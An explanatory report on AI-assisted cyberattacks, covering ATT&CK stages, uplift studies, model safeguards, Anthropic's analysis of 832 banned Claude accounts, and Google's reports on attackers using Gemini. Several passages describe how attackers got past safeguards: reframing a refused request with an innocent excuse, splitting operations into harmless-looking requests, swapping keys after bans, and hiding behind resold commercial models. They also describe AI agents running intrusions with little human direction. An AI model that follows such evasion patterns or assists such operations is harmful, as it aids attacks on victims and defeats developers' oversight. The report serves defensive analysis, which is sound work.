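# How AI lowers barriers to cyberattacks, and what model safeguards do about it

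## Stages of a cyberattack and the safeguards on AI models

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, steal from or disrupt computers without the owner's permission. The people who prepare or carry out such attacks, known as threat actors, range from teenagers to the intelligence services of large states. Many of them now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write code, research targets and draft deceptive messages. Defenders use the same models for much the same tasks. Both sides also have coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run commands and act on the results with little supervision.

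The companies that develop these models try to prevent harmful use with guardrails such as training models to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who misuse them. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* summarises a forecast to 2027 in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would still very probably increase the volume and impact of intrusions, more by improving existing methods than by creating new ones. The NCSC also expected all but the most capable states to rely on off-the-shelf models. How much guardrails can slow attackers who use those models depends partly on which stage of an attack the model is helping with.

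### An ordinary intrusion

Calder Fittings is a fictional company that makes kitchen taps and employs 300 people. A small criminal group wants to steal its customer records and hold them for ransom.

The group starts with *reconnaissance*, collecting the names of staff and suppliers and finding out what software the company exposes to the internet. This work is slow but not difficult, though knowing which details matter takes some experience. The next stage is *resource development*, in which the group rents servers, registers a web address that resembles a supplier's, and either buys malware or writes it, which takes a programmer. The group gains *initial access* when an accounts clerk opens what looks like that supplier's invoice. This stage takes skill at deception, because the message must be plausible, be written in the clerk's own language, and arrive when the clerk expects an invoice.

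Other groups get in through a vulnerability, a security flaw in the company's software, instead of through the clerk. They need an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and writing one used to be specialist work. Finding a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists yet, is even harder. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can take months of expert research.

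Once the malware runs on the clerk's laptop (*execution*), it contacts the group's server for instructions (*command and control*) and sets itself to run again after a restart (*persistence*). To stay unnoticed, the intruders make their activity look like ordinary work (*stealth*) and disable or weaken the security software that would report them (*defense impairment*). This requires detailed knowledge of operating systems and the products that protect them.

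A clerk's laptop holds little worth stealing, so the intruders look around the network (*discovery*), steal passwords (*credential access*), acquire an administrator's rights (*privilege escalation*) and move from machine to machine (*lateral movement*) until they reach the customer records. No two company networks are alike and commands often fail, so deciding what to try next used to take someone with a system administrator's experience. The intruders then have to gather the files (*collection*), reading enough of them to know which are worth money, and copy them out without setting off an alarm (*exfiltration*). If the group had also locked or wiped Calder's machines, that would have been a further stage, *impact*.

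The italicised names come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. MITRE defines a tactic as the reason for an action, such as wanting passwords, and a technique as the way of getting them. The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, according to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for company networks. Older studies count 14 tactics because MITRE split one of them, defense evasion, into stealth and defense impairment in April 2026.

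Calder's thieves went through the stages more or less in order. Real thieves double back, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that tactics have no fixed sequence and need not all occur. Researchers also use the older Cyber Kill Chain, from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which has seven phases in a fixed order, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives".

ATT&CK classifies the actions in a cyberattack but has had little to cover who, or what, decides on them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, fitted all 13,873 observed actions into the catalogue but found no entry for an AI agent that chains the stages together and changes course without a person stepping in. MITRE's October release has since added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Still, a tally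 of techniques mostly describes what happened in an intrusion, and two intrusions with the same tally can differ greatly in how much of the work a person did.

### What AI could make cheaper

Skill is the most obvious thing a would-be criminal needs to steal Calder's customer records, but time, money, language and staff also matter. A group that needs a week for each victim can manage about fifty a year. It needs money to buy malware or hire specialists it lacks, and it can fool clerks only in countries whose languages it can write. It also needs people to read the stolen files, answer the victims and keep the servers running, and a small gang may run out of people long before it runs out of targets. AI does not necessarily lower all of these barriers together. A model that writes fluent Japanese makes it easier to target Japanese victims but does not make lateral movement any easier.

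Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, assess each stage of an attack by how much time, effort and knowledge it takes and how easily it can be repeated. They think the main danger of AI is that it could make stages that used to be slow or need expertise much quicker and easier. They also distinguish two kinds of uplift, meaning the advantage AI gives people over working without it. "Capability uplift" lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, while "throughput uplift" lets attackers work faster and on more targets at once. Roughly, the first brings in novices and the second speeds up experts, though experts can gain new abilities too. The two might look identical in a yearly count of break-ins, but they are different problems for a model's developer, because withholding a single answer might stop a novice but not an expert.

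In January 2024 the NCSC already expected AI to help some attackers more than others, and estimated the uplift separately for top state actors, for organised crime and less capable states, and for low-skilled opportunists. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, describes experts as using models mostly to work faster, while non-experts rely on them for planning, troubleshooting and orchestration.

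The most careful experiment on whether AI helps novices carry out cyberattacks found little clear effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned it from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people of varying skill three simulated attacks to complete, and a randomly chosen half had the leading chatbots of 2025. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences were statistically insignificant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants. Half of those with AI encountered refusals, so the trial measured models with their guardrails on.

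Four weeks later RAND published a follow-up that largely superseded it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The title's claim about novices is an inference, because the researchers typed the instructions themselves, but it is a modest one, since the agent needed little from them beyond restarting stuck processes.

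AI also helps people who already know the work. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised break-in that looks for weaknesses. They paired participants by experience, gave one of each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and allowed everyone eight hours. Of the 20 participants with AI, 13 obtained findings inside the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The average score was 66 with AI and 27 without. However, the highest individual score went to someone working without AI, and the agent on its own never got a foothold on an internal machine. This is in some tension with RAND's result, but the two studies used different models and tasks. RAND's challenges had a defined goal, while Yu and colleagues' testers had to choose their own way through a network.

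A hacking contest with 120 AI-aided teams and 958 human teams is consistent with this. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI-aided teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 percent. AI-aided teams were slightly slower than human teams on average, but several times faster at the elite level. Teams chose whether to register as AI-aided, so some of the gap may reflect which teams made that choice.

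### Layers of safeguard, and what publication removes

Most of the best-known models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's or a partner's service. This gives the developer several places to intervene. Anthropic describes its safeguards as layers, from writing policy and training the model to real-time enforcement.

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer writes a policy, produces examples of requests that the model should decline, and trains the model on them until it declines similar ones. People look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its guardrails should prevent, and developers keep patching them. Classifiers are separate automated filters that check requests, answers or the model's internal signals for misuse, and they can stop an exchange even when the model would have complied. Anthropic's classifiers block activities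 with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware, and "high risk dual use" activities, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which defenders also do.

Account monitoring tracks one customer's activity over days or months and can lead to a ban. Identity checks, by contrast, can restore access. Anthropic has run a three-tier verification programme for security professionals since October 2026. OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) for what was then its strongest model for security work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that customers whose accounts had triggered the company's safeguards could regain access to the model by joining. Under the current version of the scheme, Daybreak, OpenAI takes into account an applicant's identity and intended use.

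Most of these safeguards are lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned parameters that make it work. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that classifiers, monitoring and bans all require control over access, which the developer no longer has. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but people who hold them can often reverse it easily. The developer also cannot recall copies. Guardrails barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

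Even on a closed model, filters can't always tell attackers from defenders, and better engineering only partly solves this problem. Calder's IT department might ask a model to check the company's private code base for common security flaws, and so might a thief who has just stolen that code. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that nobody can reliably read intent from the text of a request. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three refused one and carried out the other. Security professionals also routinely make requests that sound like part of an attack. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and about 90 percent of those who answered for exploit-writing used AI in at least a quarter of such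 cases.

Linder and colleagues propose that developers judge the technical substance of a request instead. Under their framework, developers consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it replaces, how far it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. Looking for flaws in code contributes little to an attack, writing an exploit contributes much more, and finding targets and running the exploit against them makes up most of the attack. This approach is more consistent than trusting a stated purpose, although the ratings rest on expert judgement. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that, like any check on single requests, it can miss an attacker who spreads an operation over many small requests that each look harmless. To catch this, developers need to examine activity across the whole account, or across several accounts.

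### How attackers get hold of a model

The easiest way for an attacker to get access to a model is to open an ordinary account, under a real or false name. Every layer of safeguards applies to that account, and if it is banned, the attacker has to open another, which takes time. Attackers also steal accounts, or the keys that connect a company's software to a model. The model's refusals and the filters may still work, but the victim gets the bill, the attacker's activity is harder to spot among the victim's own traffic, and the attacker benefits from any trust the developer has extended to the account.

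Others buy access from a reseller or subscribe to an AI tool that criminals sell to one another. Such a tool may run on a closed model, in which case the developer sees the seller but not the customers. The remaining route is to run an open-weight model on one's own hardware or on rented servers, where no developer monitors its use. The model may be an uncensored one, altered so that it seldom or never refuses. The security company Check Point lists much the same four routes in its 2026 report, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in*. How many attackers take each route is much harder to establish, because every method of observation covers some routes better than others.

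### Where the evidence comes from

Developers hold the most detailed records, because they can read what a customer asked, what the model answered and what the customer tried next. Guru and colleagues drew on 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned over a year, chosen because they held enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. The data leave out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed and those who used only other companies' models or their own. Developers also usually can't see what happens outside their service. A developer may watch someone build working malware and never learn whether it reached a victim, which is one reason Guru and colleagues' risk score neither requires a victim nor predicts whether an attack will succeed.

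Posts on hacking forums show what criminals complain about, recommend and pay for, including criminals whom no AI developer monitors. But the posts are also full of advertising and boasting, and the most capable groups have good reason to keep quiet.

Investigators occasionally recover chat logs from an attacker's computer or from a server the attacker left exposed. These logs can include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and can cover models that attackers run themselves. But few such logs are recovered, and they come disproportionately from careless attackers.

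Incident records, which victims and their investigators write after an attack, are the best source on actual harm, but their coverage is poor. Strom and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and ATT&CK itself is based mainly on the ones that do. It is also hard for victims to tell whether an attacker used AI. The invoice that fooled Calder's clerk looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

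Only laboratory tests can compare results on the same task with and without AI, but they don't fully reproduce real conditions. AISI's simulated networks, for example, contain no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alert. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. They want future tests to include people who can detect and counter the attack. Such tests would cost more to build, and their results would depend on how good those people are.

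## What 832 banned Claude accounts show about the stages where AI is used

Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and worked out which stages of an attack each customer wanted help with. Most wanted help writing malware and hiding it from security software, and only 54 used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. They also found that the accounts looked riskier in the second half of the year than in the first, and that an attacker's skill had little to do with how risky the account looked. The counts are fairly reliable, but the conclusions about trends and skill depend a lot on how Anthropic chose and scored the accounts.

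### From an account to a list of techniques

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators' work. For each account, the researchers summarized what the customer had done, identified the tactics and techniques in the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 sub-techniques. About 99 percent of the observations fit the part of the catalogue on company networks, and the rest fit the part on mobile phones.

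That comes to about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. So an observation seems to be one technique used by one account, no matter how many times. Someone who spent a month disguising malware and a minute asking about stolen passwords would probably add one observation for each. The data is therefore a good guide to how many attackers used Claude for something, but not to how much they used it.

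An observation also doesn't mean that anyone carried out the technique. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, used eleven months of the same data. It explains that Anthropic counted people who had Claude write code for a technique as well as people who had Claude perform it as an agent. Suppose a customer asks for a program that copies passwords from an infected laptop, hides from antivirus software and sends the passwords to a server. Anthropic could record observations for that account under credential access, defense evasion and exfiltration even if the program never left the customer's computer.

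### Mostly malware and concealment

The table gives the share of accounts that used Claude for the most common activities, with lateral movement for comparison.

| What the customer used Claude for | ATT&CK tactic | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Evading defenses, by any technique | Defense evasion | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | Resource development | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | Defense evasion | 64.7% |
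| Gathering data from a compromised machine | Collection | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | Defense evasion | 54.9% |
| Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | Defense evasion | 30.3% |
| Moving between machines | Lateral movement | 6.5% |

MITRE has since split defense evasion in two, so the 84.4 percent is not directly comparable with figures from the current catalogue. Defense evasion also overlaps heavily with malware writing. Malware is of little use if antivirus software catches it at once, so people who ask for a malicious program will usually ask for help hiding it too.

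Few of the observations involved the later stages of an intrusion. Impact and exfiltration each made up 2.8 percent, privilege escalation 2.4 percent and lateral movement 0.7 percent. Their combined share of 8.7 percent is smaller than that of defense evasion alone. Lateral movement accounted for just under a hundred observations across 54 accounts. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude with the ordinary remote-login services that intruders often use to move between machines. Attacks on cloud systems and on the directory that controls logins across a company network were also uncommon, although Guru and colleagues describe them as staples of real attacks.

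The 8.7 percent supports only limited conclusions. ATT&CK lists far more ways to evade defenses than ways to move between machines, which by itself gives defense evasion a larger share of observations. The four tactics also cover only part of what intruders do after they get in. Intruders also look around, steal passwords and gather files, and more than half of the accounts used Claude for gathering data from compromised machines. The researchers' other way of dividing the data is more reliable. It shows that most of the banned users had Claude help them build tools before an attack, mainly malicious code, while a small minority used it while working inside somebody's network.

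It isn't clear why so few did this. Guru and colleagues write that attackers are much less likely to use models for real-time decisions once they are inside a network. That is true of these accounts, but it could be because most of the attackers never got inside one. Everyone who attempts an intrusion has to prepare, but only those who succeed at the earlier stages reach lateral movement. We can't tell whether 6.5 percent is low without the same figure for attackers who work without AI, which isn't available here.

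Other explanations have more to do with Anthropic than with the attackers. People who have just broken into a company may not want to run the rest of the crime through a service whose provider can read every command. Anthropic may also find these intruders harder to spot than people who request ransomware, because system administrators give many of the same commands every day. A less likely explanation is that Claude was no use in a live network. A coding agent helped Yu and colleagues' testers inside one, though it ran a different model.

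### How the risk score works

To compare the accounts, Anthropic gave each a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. The score has three components:

- *Threat* (0 to 35 points) covers how clear the customer's malicious intent is, how skilled the customer seems, what outside intelligence Anthropic has, and what the customer does to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, from the customer's prompts and use of tools.
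- *Vulnerability* (0 to 35 points) has nothing to do with security flaws here. It covers how capable the model is of enabling the harm, and how the customer reached it. Coding agents and direct connections from other software get the most points because they can automate actions.
- *Impact* (0 to 30 points) combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences.

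Anthropic adds threat, vulnerability and impact together. Security professionals more often multiply them, reasoning that an attack needs all three. Guru and colleagues wanted instead to identify the accounts and techniques that most deserve defenders' attention, so they did not want one missing component to cancel out the other two.

Two invented accounts show the difference. One belongs to a member of the gang that robbed Calder Fittings. He has said what he wants the malware for and now has a working copy, but there is no sign that the gang has used it. He might score 25 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. The other belongs to a teenager who has defaced a school website with a little help from Claude. He or she might score 10 points for each component.

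Adding gives the gang member 53 and the teenager 30. Multiplying the components, each as a fraction of its maximum, gives the gang member 25/35 × 28/35 × 0/30, which is zero, and the teenager 10/35 × 10/35 × 10/30, or about 3 on a scale of 100. A developer who multiplied would investigate the teenager first and ignore the gang until it had a victim. Investigators can give impact points for potential harm, so working malware would seldom get exactly zero for impact, but a very low impact score would have much the same effect.

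The researchers also worried about the opposite case, in which an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user means no harm, so multiplying would again give a score of zero, but Anthropic would want to know that its model had done this.

Because the method adds points together, very different accounts can end up with the same total. The accidental exploit might get 0 points for threat, 33 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, and so tie with the gang member at 53. As Guru and colleagues acknowledge, the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Adding up the scores of many cases would not give an estimate of damage either. Estimating damage requires a model of the whole path from what an AI system can do to what happens to the victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity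 Risks* (2025) attempts this and reports tentative results for nine risk models.

The name "enablement" is also a little misleading. To know how much Claude enabled someone to do, we would need to know what that person could have done without it, and an account record doesn't contain that. A skilled programmer who saved an afternoon and a novice who could never have written the malware alone might leave similar transcripts. This matters for judging who gains from AI, because Guru and colleagues sometimes treat a high score as if it meant high uplift.

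### Did the accounts get riskier?

Anthropic rated 33.5 percent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1 percent in the second. The researchers conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their actions carry higher risk. A rising percentage can't show that the number of attackers grew, particularly when the sample excludes every banned account with too little detail. The percentages better support the claim about risk, although the increase is less alarming than it sounds.

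Nearly all of the change seems to be from the low tier to the medium tier. Verizon reports that Anthropic put fewer than 1 percent of the 793 accounts in the eleven-month data into the high and critical tiers. Scores also appear to be most concentrated near the border between low and medium, since a third of the accounts were above it in one half of the year and more than half in the other. A small general rise in scores would therefore move many accounts across the border. For example, if the scores formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would produce the whole change.

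A rise of that size could have several causes besides attackers getting more ambitious. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators got better at recognising live intrusions during the year, more of those accounts would have entered the sample even if attackers had changed nothing. The score also includes points for what the model can do and for the use of coding agents, so a customer who made the same request to a stronger model in the second half of the year could get a higher score. That would reflect a real increase in what attackers can get from Claude, but it wouldn't show that they had become more dangerous in any other way.

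The researchers' better evidence that behaviour changed is the shift in the mix of techniques. Account discovery, in which intruders find out which user accounts exist in a system, rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2 percent. The category that includes malware writing fell by 12 percent, and phishing, the use of deceptive messages, fell by 8.6 percent. On this basis, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, says that attackers' use of AI shifted from getting into systems towards what they do once inside.

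Guru and colleagues are more cautious in the full study, where they call the shift "subtle" and report that the most common techniques and their frequency didn't change much. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves. They also write that the overall pattern of heavy AI use early in an attack and light use late remained stable over the year. Both descriptions can be true, since a distribution can tilt slightly and keep its shape, but someone who read only the summary would expect a much bigger change.

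The size of the shift depends on whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If phishing started at, say, 20 percent of accounts, a relative fall of 8.6 percent would take it to a little over 18 percent, while a fall of 8.6 percentage points would take it to 11.4 percent. The wording, "an 8.9% increase" in occurrences, suggests relative changes.

The techniques may not always show that an attacker has entered a network. The researchers argue that account discovery and automated exfiltration imply this, which would follow if Claude had performed them inside the network. But the data also cover people who had Claude write code for later use, and a data-stealing program written in advance might well list the accounts on a machine and send files out automatically. So some of the apparent move into victims' networks could be a move towards malware with more features. The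 researchers, who have read the underlying records, do report seeing more low- and mid-skill attackers use Claude in live operations. Still, a count of live operations separate from the count of techniques would be useful.

### Why skill and breadth predicted so little

Investigators have traditionally judged attackers partly by their technical skill and by how many techniques they command, but both were only weakly correlated with the risk score. Because the score includes skill, Guru and colleagues removed that component before measuring how skill correlated with the rest. Skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the remaining score (r = 0.28). The number of techniques accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in the score (r = 0.27).

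Removing skill from the score also hardly changed the accounts' ranking. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. So the highest scores did not come mainly from skill points.

Anthropic's explanation for the result is that AI can now do highly technical work for attackers. The least skilled attackers in the data used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a smaller gap than one would expect if attackers had to learn each technique themselves. A novice who asks a coding agent for a complete piece of malware may get persistence, concealment and data theft without knowing any of those terms.

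This is plausible, and it fits RAND's follow-up test, in which Claude Code needed no expert instructions. But a weak correlation can also have more ordinary causes, such as measurement error. Claude judges skill from what customers type and which tools they use, and an expert in a hurry may type the same short request as a beginner. The more errors there are in the skill grades, the weaker any correlation with them will be.

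Selection could have the same effect. Skilled, dangerous attackers who avoided detection are especially likely to be missing from the data, as are unskilled, fairly harmless ones who left too little detail to analyse. Both groups would strengthen the correlation between skill and risk, so without them it could be weak among the remaining accounts even if it were strong among attackers in general.

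There is also no earlier figure to compare it with. The researchers say that 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago. But an investigator then would have counted techniques used in an attack, while Anthropic also counts techniques that someone only had Claude write code for. The correlations therefore give Anthropic a good reason not to rank its suspects by apparent skill, but they are much weaker evidence that AI has closed the gap between novices and experts.

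The choice of interface made little difference either. About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, but customers who used only the chat window, only a direct software connection or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is slightly surprising because the score gives extra points for using coding agents. Either those points are few, or the people using the chat window scored higher on other parts of the score.

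### Lateral movement and scaffolding

The way an account used Claude was a better guide to its risk. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, making lateral movement the strongest marker of high risk among the techniques. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the whole group to use Claude for tasks such as stealing stored passwords and logging in to other machines remotely. Some of these comparisons rest on very few accounts, since fewer than 12 used the remote-login services.

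Part of this relationship may be built into the score. Classifiers and investigators give points for harmful consequences, and someone moving through a victim's network is closer to causing harm than someone with a half-finished script. The researchers removed skill from the score before correlating the two, but lateral movement is harder to separate out because it can affect several components at once. Even so, it makes sense for a developer to respond more urgently to a customer who appears to be inside someone else's network than to one who is writing malware.

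Guru and colleagues doubt that this marker will last, because using AI inside networks won't set attackers apart if more of them start doing it. They expect attackers to differ instead in their scaffolding, the software they build around a model to give it tools and link its steps together. Their main example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign of 2025, which got the maximum score of 100 with only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had set up Claude Code to carry out many stages of the attack with little human direction.

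One case is enough to show that counting techniques misses something important, but not that scaffolding is what generally separates dangerous attackers from the rest. The score has no component for scaffolding beyond the points for using an automated interface, so the researchers could not test the idea across the 832 accounts as they tested skill. The campaign also had other reasons to score highly, including state backing and successful break-ins at government targets.

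Scaffolding might not last as a marker either. RAND's researchers needed only an ordinary coding agent. As general-purpose agents get better at planning and recovering from errors, attackers will have less need for elaborate scaffolding, and an autonomous operation may look like any other long coding session.

Anthropic has still responded to the findings by expanding its classifiers and its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, to catch the techniques that go with high scores. It is also developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions. Filters on single requests have a fair chance of catching the large majority who want malware written, but the few who work inside networks are more likely to show up in those chains.

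### Who is missing from the data

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, a commentary on the 2025 espionage campaign by the research firm Forrester, argues that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers try to use their models. It also says Anthropic should have mapped its report on the campaign to a framework such as ATT&CK, which the 832-account study now does on a larger scale. But Anthropic chose the accounts, designed the score and had its own model grade part of it, and it has an interest in how people see both the danger of AI and the quality of its safeguards. I don't think this is a reason to distrust the counts.

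 They are unflattering in places, since they show hundreds of people getting some use out of Claude before Anthropic banned them.

The sample also includes only attackers who chose Claude. Because Claude Code is a programming tool, one would expect many of them to be malware writers. Somebody who only wants a convincing email in Japanese can get it from almost any chatbot. The requirement for enough detail probably increases the share of malware writers, because a coding agent's session includes commands and their results, and usually leaves more to analyse than a short chat. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of attackers, since an attacker who opened a new account after a ban could appear twice, and a gang sharing one account would appear once.

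The data stop in March 2026 and cover models that were generally available by then. Stronger models have come out since. The finding that attackers made little use of AI inside networks is the most likely to be out of date, because that work depends on an agent's ability to plan and recover from mistakes.

Attackers who stopped using Claude are the hardest gap in the data to account for. An attacker whom Claude refused might have given up, rephrased the request, or switched to another company's model or an open-weight one, and Anthropic can see only the rephrasing. The better its safeguards work against an activity, the more people seeking help with it will go elsewhere, and the rarer it will look in Anthropic's records. A low figure for lateral movement could therefore mean that attackers seldom use AI for it, or that those who do have learned to use something other than Claude.

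## Google's reports on attackers' use of Gemini, 2025 to 2026

Google has more sources of evidence about attackers than Anthropic does. It develops the Gemini models, so it can read people's requests to them, and it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group published six reports on how attackers use AI. In the first, state-backed groups mostly used Gemini to save time on routine work. In the sixth, an attacker had set up software that turned newly published security fixes into exploits and launched them without human direction. The reports consist mainly of selected cases, so they are better evidence of what some attackers have done than of how many attackers do it.

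### Routine work for state-backed groups

The first report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), had chapters on government-backed groups from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Google found state-backed groups from more than 20 countries misusing Gemini, but none that had discovered a novel technique with it. The groups used Gemini to fix code, translate, research targets and read about known vulnerabilities. Some also tried to get ransomware code with publicly available jailbreaks, but Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) lists these attempts as failures.

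That finding is now almost two years old, and it is less reassuring than it sounds. A group could fail at every jailbreak it tried and still get a lot of help, because translating text or fixing a bug doesn't require a jailbreak. Mandiant also reports that the groups had models write harmless pieces of code to assemble later.

By November 2025 some attackers had become better at getting past refusals. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, describes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* an attacker who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini refused. The attacker then gave an innocent reason for the request, received useful information, and reused that excuse for several weeks. Joyce also describes a suspected Chinese group that sought Gemini's help with reconnaissance, phishing, lateral movement, command and control, and exfiltration, all in one campaign.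 North Korean and Iranian groups were also using AI throughout their operations. Few of the users Anthropic banned wanted help with lateral movement, but at least one state-linked group did.

The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and names groups from the same four countries. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer. North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters used Gemini to look up defence companies, technical jobs and salaries. A Chinese group used it to analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against specific American targets. Google still concluded that no state-backed group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities".

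Google responded in largely the same way throughout this period. It disabled the attackers' accounts and used what it learned to improve its classifiers and train Gemini to refuse similar requests. SecurityBrief US describes a similar response to the cases in the September 2026 report.

### Malware that calls a model while running

In 2025 Google began to find malware that gets some of its instructions from a language model. Once it is running on the victim's machine, the malware sends a request to an AI service and runs the commands or code it gets back. Most malware instead has its instructions built in or fetches them from the attacker's server.

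This gives antivirus software less to recognise, because part of the harmful code isn't in the file and may differ each time. It also lets the malware adapt to the machine it has landed on. But the malware depends on a provider continuing to answer its requests. If the gang that robbed Calder Fittings had built its malware this way, every copy might have relied on the same access key, and the provider could have disabled them all by cancelling that key. The provider could also have read the requests, or trained its model to refuse them.

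The first case Google saw in a live operation was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. It looked like an image generator, but in the background it used a model to generate commands for gathering system information and copying documents. Joyce writes that Google disabled assets associated with the group and strengthened Gemini. But PROMPTSTEAL reached its model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, so neither step would have blocked its access.

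Other malware did use Gemini. PROMPTFLUX, which Mandiant calls experimental, had Gemini rewrite its code every hour to avoid detection. HONESTCUE had Gemini write the part of the program that downloads and starts another piece of malware. Google's analysts think that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE. They say its request to Gemini would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from. Ordinary programs also download and open files, so a filter that checks single requests would have trouble catching it, but the provider could close the account once somebody had found the malware.

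The developers of PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, seem to have expected account bans. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* explains that the malware sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the place to tap or swipe. The malware's operators can replace the Gemini access key remotely, without reinstalling anything on the phone, so a ban on one account would interrupt PROMPTSPY only until they supplied another key. Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY and found no infected apps in its official store.

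An attacker could avoid depending on an outside provider by running an open-weight model on a rented server. The malware would then depend on that server, which defenders could still block or seize. Most malware already depends on a server in this way.

### Criminal services built on commercial models

Some criminals who thought they had stopped using commercial models were still using them. Sellers on underground forums advertised the Xanthorox toolkit as a custom, self-hosted AI that protected customers' privacy and could write malware and ransomware. Google's analysts found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, joined together with open-source software. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could connect to the service.

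Google's February report presents Xanthorox as typical of how criminals struggle to develop their own models, although it is the only such service the analysts examine in detail. Other sellers' services may well work differently. Where a service works like Xanthorox, its customers are mistaken about their privacy, and the commercial developers have more control than the advertisement suggests, because they can interrupt service for every customer at once by closing the seller's accounts.

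Sellers then need new accounts, which they can get in many ways. Google's analysts found that attackers were stealing access keys from poorly secured open-source tools and that a black market was reselling them. In March 2026 a criminal group also compromised LiteLLM, a widely used package that connects companies' software to AI models, which could have exposed many more keys. One state-backed group linked to China pooled accounts from several AI companies, and another state-backed group tried to use a script that registers premium accounts in bulk. These methods weaken Google's main response, which is to close accounts, because closing one does less to hinder an attacker who already has another.

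### The zero-day of May 2026

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let an intruder skip two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage systems through a web browser. The criminals would still have had to steal or buy a valid username and password first.

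Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find the flaw and exploit it, though it did not think the model was Gemini. Its evidence that a model was involved came from the exploit script, which was laid out like a textbook example and had many explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up.

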